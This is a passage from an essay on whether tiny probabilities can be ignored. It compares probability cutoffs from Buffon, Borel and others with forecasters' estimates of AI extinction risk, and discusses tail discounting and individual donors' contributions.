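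The highest estimate dominates this kind of average. If the sceptic also gave 1 per cent weight to somebody who was 90 per cent sure of doom, the average would rise to almost 1 per cent. A mugger could use the same method by telling his story very confidently and asking for only a little weight. The weight therefore has to reflect evidence that the other person might know something, such as years of work on AI, and a stranger's confidence is very little evidence of that.

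With the same 1 per cent weight on the 3 per cent estimate, a geometric average gives a much lower answer, about 1.1 in ten million, because it averages the orders of magnitude and leaves the sceptic's figure almost unchanged. Which average is right depends on the kind of disagreement, and disagreement about AI is partly of two kinds. If the weights are probabilities that each view is correct, the ordinary average is right, since it follows from the rules of probability. The geometric average makes more sense if everyone is trying to measure the same quantity and their errors are equally likely to be too high or too low by a given factor.

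The XPT's answers show how much the choice matters. The figures below give the risk of extinction caused by AI, without the seven zeros, as a constant yearly risk from 2023 to 2100.

| Average of 156 answers | Risk per year | Equivalent risk by 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.12% | about 9% |
| Median | 0.013% | about 1% |
| Geometric mean | 0.0055% | about 0.4% |

The mean is 22 times the geometric mean. The highest answer alone, equivalent to about 92 per cent by 2100, would add 0.6 percentage points to a simple average of the 156 total risks, which is more than the geometric mean itself. Replacing the lowest answer, 1 in 100 billion, with 1 in a quadrillion would reduce the geometric mean by about 6 per cent, but would not change the median or noticeably change the mean.

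The institute's follow-up found that, on the questions that have resolved, the median forecast was more accurate than a typical individual's by about one standard deviation, a large improvement. This gives some support for combining answers, and is a reason to be wary of a single very low estimate when most of a group disagrees with it. But Narayanan and Kapoor object that averaging can't remove a bias that most of the group shares, and nobody can check for such a bias here.

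### Whether any estimate is reliable enough for policy

Narayanan and Kapoor would reject all of these averages. They argue that a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic in only three ways, and that none of them works for extinction from AI. The first is to use past cases, as car insurers do, but nothing sufficiently like AI extinction has happened before. The second is to use a good theory, as physics provides for asteroids, but no comparable theory exists for technological progress and government. The third is personal judgement, which they call "feelings dressed up as numbers". They read XPT participants' written reasons and found mostly the kind of speculation that anyone might offer.

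They also suspect that the published figures are too high. People who think AI will transform the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about existential risk are more likely to take up forecasting. Scoring could also raise the estimates. A forecaster who gives a probability of 0 and is wrong receives an infinite penalty on the logarithmic score, so one who is unsure has a reason to choose the upper part of their range.

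This last point is weaker than it looks. A person who thinks the risk is equally likely to be 1 in 100 or 1 in 10 million gets the best expected score by reporting the average, about 0.5 per cent. Narayanan and Kapoor say the middle of the range might better express the person's belief. But the average is the relevant number for someone deciding what to do about the risk, and reporting it isn't an exaggeration.

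They argue that a government shouldn't restrict people's freedom based on a risk estimate it can't explain to them. Their example of a burdensome restriction is a limit on the open release of AI models. They say explicitly that the burden of proof is unequal. Those who want restrictions must defend their high estimates, while the essay leaves possible reasons for underestimating the risk out of its scope.

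This is a reasonable view about who has to justify a restriction, but it doesn't help someone who wants to apply a cutoff, because that person is also relying on a number. The claim that the risk of extinction from AI is below one in a million needs support from past cases, a theory or good judgement just as much as the claim that it is 10 per cent. If anything it needs more, since it rules out a much wider range of possibilities. Narayanan and Kapoor's point that a track record can't reveal exaggerated tail risks doesn't help either, because a record of a few hundred questions would be equally unlikely to reveal that someone had put a 1 in 1,000 risk at one in ten million.

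Narayanan and Kapoor want policies that are compatible with a range of estimates and do some good even if the risk is negligible. One reader of the essay agreed, but thought the policies should also do some good if the risk is high. A government that followed both pieces of advice would not need a cutoff, because it would never treat the risk as zero or have to settle on a probability.

Another reader pointed out that even an accurate estimate can be low because people are expected to prevent the catastrophe. Suppose astronomers find a large asteroid on course for the Earth, and everyone is certain that a space agency will deflect it. The probability of extinction is then close to zero, but cancelling the mission for that reason would be absurd. Some XPT forecasters gave low figures for AI because they expected governments to regulate it and people to defend themselves. A government that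 used those figures to justify doing nothing would remove one of the reasons they were low.

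## The distances, and what changes them

Most of the low estimates of AI risk are higher than most of the proposed cutoffs. The exceptions are the superforecasters' estimate for extinction by 2030 and two very low individual answers. The table compares ten estimates with the cutoffs of Buffon (1 in 10,000), Condorcet (1 in 144,768), Borel (one in a million) and Monton (1 in 2 quadrillion). Each entry is a gap in orders of magnitude, so +2 means the estimate is 100 times the cutoff and −2 means it is one hundredth of the cutoff.

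| Estimate | Probability | Buffon | Condorcet | Borel | Monton |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XPT superforecasters, AI catastrophe by 2100 | 2.13% | +2.3 | +3.5 | +4.3 | +13.6 |
| XPT superforecasters, AI extinction by 2100 | 0.38% | +1.6 | +2.7 | +3.6 | +12.9 |
| Sceptics of 2023, existential catastrophe by 2100 | 0.12% | +1.1 | +2.2 | +3.1 | +12.4 |
| Noah Smith's earlier figure, extinction, no date | 0.1% | +1.0 | +2.2 | +3.0 | +12.3 |
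| Expert panel of 2026, AI catastrophe by 2030 if progress is slow | 0.08% | +0.9 | +2.1 | +2.9 | +12.2 |
| XPT superforecasters, AI catastrophe by 2030 | 0.01% | 0 | +1.2 | +2.0 | +11.3 |
| XPT superforecasters who best predicted others, AI extinction by 2050 | 0.002% | −0.7 | +0.5 | +1.3 | +10.6 |
| XPT superforecasters, AI extinction by 2030 | 1 in a million | −2.0 | −0.8 | 0 | +9.3 |
| Thorstad, Carlsmith's event by 2070 | 2 in 10 million | −2.7 | −1.5 | −0.7 | +8.6 |
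| Lowest non-zero XPT answer, AI extinction by 2100 | 1 in 100 billion | −7.0 | −5.8 | −5.0 | +4.3 |

The first five estimates lie above all four cutoffs. The sixth, the superforecasters' figure for AI catastrophe by 2030, equals Buffon's cutoff. Buffon counted a probability of exactly 1 in 10,000 as zero, so someone who followed him could ignore this estimate. The estimate for extinction by 2050 falls below Buffon's cutoff but above the others. The one-in-a-million estimate for extinction by 2030 falls below Buffon's and Condorcet's cutoffs and equals Borel's. Thorstad's estimate and the lowest tournament answer fall below those three cutoffs.

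All ten estimates are above Monton's cutoff. The lowest is 20,000 times as high as the cutoff, and Thorstad's is more than 400 million times as high.

Changing the date from 2030 to 2100 raises the superforecasters' estimate for extinction by 3.6 orders of magnitude. Asking about catastrophe instead of extinction raises the estimate by 2 orders for 2030, but by only 0.7 for 2100. Switching from Borel's cutoff to Monton's adds 9.3 orders to every gap, which is more than either of those changes and about the distance between the highest and lowest estimates in the table.

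Some of the estimates closest to a cutoff could easily have fallen on the other side of it. Thorstad's estimate is only a factor of five below Borel's cutoff, and the 2050 figure, which comes from just 16 people, is a factor of five below Buffon's. Measurement errors may be much larger than a factor of five. If asking for odds reduced the superforecasters' 0.38 per cent to about 5 in a million, the gap from Buffon's cutoff would change from +1.6 to −1.3 orders of magnitude. Allowing for doubt about a sceptic's argument raises the estimate instead. A 5 per cent chance that Thorstad's argument is wrong, with a 1 per cent risk if it is, would change his gap from Buffon's cutoff from −2.7 to +0.7.

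### Matching the units

Buffon and Condorcet took their cutoffs from risks of dying within a day, while the table compares them with risks that build up over years or decades. Spreading the estimates over days gives very different gaps. The XPT closed in October 2022, about 78 years before the end of 2100. If the risk is the same every year, the superforecasters' 0.38 per cent becomes

0.0038 / 78 ≈ 0.000049 a year, or about 1 in 20,000

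0.000049 / 365 ≈ 0.00000013 a day, or about 1 in 7.5 million

The daily risk is about 750 times smaller than Buffon's cutoff, so the gap falls from +1.6 to −2.9, even though the underlying risk estimate and the cutoff are unchanged.

The next table reverses the calculation and gives the largest risk of extinction by 2100 that someone could ignore under each cutoff, depending on whether the cutoff applies to the whole period, to each year or to each day.

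| Cutoff | Whole period | Each year | Each day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buffon | 0.01% | 0.8% | 94% |
| Condorcet | 0.0007% | 0.05% | 18% |
| Borel | 0.0001% | 0.008% | 2.8% |
| Monton | 1 in 2 quadrillion | 1 in 26 trillion | 1 in 70 billion |

On the daily reading, someone who was 90 per cent sure that AI would kill everyone by 2100 could follow Buffon and ignore the risk every day, because they would put the daily risk at about 1 in 12,000, which is below his cutoff.

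That is absurd, but it doesn't follow that the risk should be counted over the whole period to 2100. Buffon's man of 56 can sensibly go through the day without thinking about death and still make a will, because the will covers all the days that follow. It would be reasonable to add up the risk over the time that a decision affects. At a constant rate, the superforecasters' 0.38 per cent passes Buffon's cutoff after about two years. If a law on AI stayed in force for a decade, the risk over that time would be about 5 in 10,000, five times the cutoff.

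The constant rate is doubtful, because the superforecasters put almost none of their risk before 2030 and the danger might be concentrated around a few events, such as the first use of a much more capable system. The average daily risk would exceed Buffon's cutoff only if the whole 0.38 per cent fell within 38 days. A forecaster who expected such a short period of danger could apply a daily cutoff and still take the risk seriously, but only once the period had begun, when it might be too late to prepare.

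### Cutting one risk into many

People can divide a risk by cause as well as by period, so choosing a sensible period doesn't solve the whole problem. Suppose there are 39 equally likely ways in which AI could cause extinction by 2100, such as an engineered virus, a war that an automated system starts by mistake, or a takeover by one company's AI. If their combined probability is 0.38 per cent, each has a probability just under 1 in 10,000, and someone who applies Buffon's cutoff to each separately would ignore them all.

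Lower cutoffs require finer divisions. Splitting the risk into pathways that each fall below Borel's cutoff would take about 3,800 of them. To get below Monton's, one could divide the 78 years into periods of about a third of a millisecond. Nobody would divide the risk this finely in practice, but a rule for rational choice shouldn't depend on people not thinking to do so.

Kosonen calls this the Outcome Individuation Problem. If every outcome has a probability below the cutoff, removing them all leaves no probabilities to rescale. Beckstead and Thomas give the example of a lifespan chosen at random between 0 and 1 year. Each exact length has a probability of zero, so even the smallest cutoff excludes all of them.

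People can also bring a risk above a cutoff by combining outcomes. For 2030, the superforecasters' median for extinction was one in a million from AI, which equals Borel's cutoff, and 4 in a million from natural causes. Adding the medians gives roughly 5 in a million for extinction from either cause. That is five times the cutoff, so a person who asks about extinction in general, rather than only extinction from AI, has to count the risk.

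Treating two outcomes as different only if one is better than the other would not solve this problem. It would merge two forms of extinction that were equally bad and happened at the same moment. But Kosonen points out that extinction on 16 February is slightly better than extinction on 15 February, since people get an extra day of life. Extinction would therefore still be divided into days, and someone could end up ignoring it however high the total risk was.

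### Discounting the extremes

Beckstead and Thomas propose a better repair, which they call tail discounting, but they don't endorse it. A person lists the possible outcomes from worst to best. With Buffon's cutoff, she sets aside the worst outcomes until their combined probability reaches 1 in 10,000, then does the same with the best. She compares her options by the expected value of the remaining outcomes and uses the ones she set aside only to break ties.

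Dividing extinction into days or pathways no longer matters, because it doesn't change how outcomes rank from best to worst, and a hundred small pieces at the bottom of that ranking have the same combined probability as one large piece.

If extinction is the worst possible outcome and AI is its only possible cause, tail discounting gives nearly the same results as the table of gaps. The superforecasters' 0.38 per cent would fall by 0.01 percentage points, to about 0.37 per cent. Someone who put AI extinction at one in a million would ignore it completely. Other causes of extinction change the result because they share the bottom of the list of outcomes with AI. With a total extinction risk of 5 in a million for 2030 and Borel's cutoff, she would ignore only a fifth of that risk and count the rest.

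The results change completely if some futures are worse than extinction. Kosonen thinks there is a non-negligible chance of this, because human and animal suffering might outweigh everything good in the world. Suppose someone gives such futures a 1 in 1,000 chance. Those futures more than fill the worst 1 in 10,000 on that person's list, so extinction falls somewhere in the middle and has to be counted, even if its probability is 1 in 100 billion. None of the negative gaps in the table would then be a reason to ignore AI extinction.

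So whether she can ignore a small chance of extinction depends mainly on how likely she thinks something worse is, a question the XPT didn't include. Kosonen admits that some people will see this as a failure of tail discounting, because they adopted a cutoff to ignore improbable disasters. They have a point, but anyone who wants a cutoff to exclude small risks of extinction still needs another answer to the problem of dividing outcomes.

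#### Treating extinction as a smaller disaster

Another version, which Kosonen calls stochastic discounting, replaces the value of an extreme outcome instead of setting the outcome aside. Suppose a government is deciding whether to permit an AI system. It puts the chance of an accident that kills a million people at 1 in 1,000 and the chance of extinction at one in a million. Ordinary expected value gives

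0.001 × 1,000,000 + 0.000001 × 8,000,000,000 = 9,000 deaths

With Buffon's cutoff, stochastic discounting treats extinction as only as bad as the worst disaster for which the chance of something at least that bad reaches 1 in 10,000. Here that disaster is the accident, so extinction counts as a million deaths and the expected total is 1,001 deaths. The government still counts the chance of extinction, but ignores almost all the harm beyond that of an ordinary accident.

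#### What the repairs cost

Both repairs allow a person to push a risk below the cutoff by bundling it with other possibilities. Kosonen's example is a bet with equal chances of winning $1 and losing $1 million, which any sensible person would refuse. Now suppose a person has a 2 per cent chance of having to take the bet and otherwise gets $1. The chance of losing the million is now 1 per cent. Someone who ignores the worst 1 per cent of outcomes would agree to this in advance, even though she would want to back out if she had to take the bet.

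Thorstad's answers about Carlsmith's premises raise the same difficulty. Together they imply a risk of about 2 in 10 million, which is below Borel's cutoff. But if the first two premises came true, so that companies could build powerful AI systems and had strong incentives to deploy them, his other four answers would imply a risk of about 1.5 in a million, which is above that cutoff. If alignment also turned out to be difficult, the remaining answers would imply about 1 in 680, nearly 15 times Buffon's cutoff. Someone who shared his views and used Borel's cutoff would ignore the risk today and lose the years in which he could have prepared, even though he knew he would take the risk very seriously if these three things happened.

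Beckstead and Thomas raise the stranger objection that avoiding long shots in these ways makes decisions depend on remote places that nobody can affect. Suppose there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that a distant galaxy contains immense suffering. Under tail discounting, the possibilities with that suffering would fill the ignored bottom of the list, so a tiny risk of extinction on Earth would mostly count. If astronomers then ruled out life in that galaxy, people could ignore the extinction risk again.

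*In Defense of Timidity*, a philosophy paper that supports tail discounting, makes a modest adjustment by replacing the single cutoff with a range. It argues that "tiny" is vague in the same way as "tall", which means something different among professional basketball players. In its example, people never ignore a probability above one in a billion and always ignore one below one in a quadrillion. Between the two, they normally draw the line at one in a trillion, but may move it to avoid treating two nearly identical options very differently. On those figures, people would have to count nine of the ten estimates in the table. The tenth, 1 in 100 billion, lies within the range and would normally count too. A range makes the cutoff less abrupt, but these figures are only examples, and someone could just as easily choose a range around Buffon's cutoff.

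#### Losing the best outcomes

Tail discounting also excludes the best outcomes, which weakens the case for caring so much about extinction. The largest estimates of what extinction would destroy assume that people will settle other planets or create digital minds. Someone who puts the probability of these futures below the cutoff would ignore them, so Kosonen asks whether the remaining value is enough to justify spending money on AI safety.

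She compares donating $10,000 to a charity that distributes mosquito nets, which saves about 2.5 lives, with donating it to AI safety, which lowers the risk of an AI catastrophe by about 1 in 10 billion. The AI safety donation does more good if the catastrophe would prevent more than 25 billion future lives. To reach that number with 11 billion people alive at any time, each living for 80 years, humanity would have to survive for an expected 265 years or so, which she finds plausible.

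Kosonen's calculation assumes that the risk of catastrophe over the next century is 0.1 per cent and that $1 billion would remove a hundredth of it. A lower risk makes the AI donation less effective, so more future lives have to be at stake to justify it. If the total risk is one in a million, with the other assumptions unchanged, the number of lives needed rises to 25 trillion, or about 180,000 years of human history. With Thorstad's total, it is about 114 trillion, or some 830,000 years. Kosonen mentions that species related to humans have lasted about a million years on average, so even 830,000 years isn't out of the question. A very low estimate therefore makes the case for spending depend on a much longer future, but doesn't automatically defeat it.

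### The change one actor makes

All the gaps in the table concern the total risk. Someone who applies a cutoff to the difference their own action makes has to compare the cutoff with a smaller number. If a programme removes a thousandth of the superforecasters' 0.38 per cent risk of extinction, it lowers the probability by 3.8 in a million, which is less than Buffon's or Condorcet's cutoff but nearly four times Borel's. A donor who pays for a millionth of the programme lowers the probability by 3.8 in a trillion, which is about 260,000 times smaller than Borel's cutoff but still 7,600 times Monton's.

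If the total risk is Thorstad's 2 in 10 million, the same donor changes the probability by about 2 in 10 quadrillion. That is less than half of Monton's cutoff, the lowest of the four, so the donor could ignore the effect under any of them.

No action can remove more than the whole risk, so a negative gap in the table means that every possible reduction is below the cutoff too. When the gap is positive, a reduction can still be below the cutoff if it removes only a small share of the risk. Reducing a 0.38 per cent risk by more than 1 in 10,000, for example, requires removing more than 2.6 per cent of it, which a large government might manage but an ordinary donor could not.

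#### The case for using the total

Tarsney argues that people should care about how things turn out, not about how much of the result is due to them. The programme's effect on the chance of extinction, like a single vote's effect on a candidate's chance of winning, is a tiny difference between two larger probabilities. The programme lowers the chance of extinction from 0.38 per cent to about 0.3796 per cent, and both figures are well above Buffon's cutoff.

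Ignoring small changes in risk can also lead gradually to disaster. Suppose a government disregards any change in the risk of extinction below 1 in 10,000. It receives 20,000 proposals in turn, each of which brings a small, certain benefit and adds 1 in 20,000 to the risk. It accepts them all, which makes extinction certain. The government would surely prefer the starting point to this outcome, even though it preferred each step to the one before.

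Tarsney proves a general version of this result and regards such circular preferences as a very serious problem. He concedes that the circle may be extremely long. Someone who ignores only differences below one in a quadrillion could make a quadrillion choices before contradicting herself. This defends a cutoff as low as Monton's well, but it defends Buffon's less well, because 10,000 or so small decisions about a technology aren't hard to imagine.

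#### The case for using one's own contribution

It seems natural for someone deciding where to give money to ask what each choice would change. Kosonen describes a donor who sorts the possibilities into three groups: AI causes a catastrophe whatever she does, her donation prevents one, or no catastrophe happens in any case. If she ignores the possibility that her donation prevents a catastrophe because it is so improbable, giving to AI safety looks no better than doing nothing, and she gives the money to the malaria charity instead.

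A technical argument also favours looking at contributions. Suppose Pascal already believes he has a fair chance of going to heaven. An enormous reward is then not improbable for him, so tail discounting based on totals won't remove the mugger's promise from his calculation, and he may have to hand over his wallet. If he looks only at what paying would add to his prospects, the promised reward is improbable and he can ignore it. This matters because people adopt cutoffs largely to deal with cases like this.

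But this approach can rank just three options in a circle. In another of Kosonen's examples, the risk of an AI catastrophe is 5 per cent, and a donor ignores any difference in that risk of less than 2 percentage points. She can save two lives through a malaria charity, reduce the risk to 3 per cent through a pure AI safety project, or save one life and reduce the risk to 4 per cent through a mixed project.

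- She prefers the pure project to the malaria charity, because a difference of 2 points is large enough to count.
- She prefers the malaria charity to the mixed project, because she ignores a difference of 1 point and two lives are better than one.
- She prefers the mixed project to the pure one, because she again ignores 1 point and one life is better than none.

Whatever she chooses, she would rather have chosen something else. Comparing each option only with doing nothing avoids this circularity, but Kosonen shows that it can lead her to choose an option that is never better than another and sometimes worse.

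#### Adding contributions together

As a possible compromise, each donor could consider what everyone working on the problem can achieve together. Kosonen suggests that each person could either adopt a cutoff low enough that the group never ignores something it ought to do, or reason as if they faced everyone's choices themselves, one after another. On her figures, 100,000 donations of $10,000 would together lower the risk by 1 in 100,000.

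Adding donations together doesn't justify paying the mugger. If a million people each pay him, their chances of a reward don't add up, because either he has magical powers or he doesn't. Donations to AI safety can add up if each one pays for more work and the work is useful. But if the whole field is pursuing a method that can't succeed, a million donations achieve no more than one, and the donors' position is closer to that of the mugger's victims.

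The joint figure still depends on the total risk, because it is a hundredth of a 0.1 per cent chance of catastrophe. A hundredth of the superforecasters' 0.38 per cent is 3.8 in 100,000, which is above Condorcet's cutoff but below Buffon's. If the total risk were one in a million, the joint figure would be 1 in 100 million, a hundredth of Borel's cutoff.

Whether an effect passes the cutoff also depends on who belongs to the group. If a donor counts only the people who give this year, their combined effect may be too small to pass Buffon's cutoff, but it may well pass if she counts everyone who will ever work on the problem. Kosonen finds no clear limit on whom to include, and observes that someone who includes enough other people may hardly ever be able to ignore a small probability.
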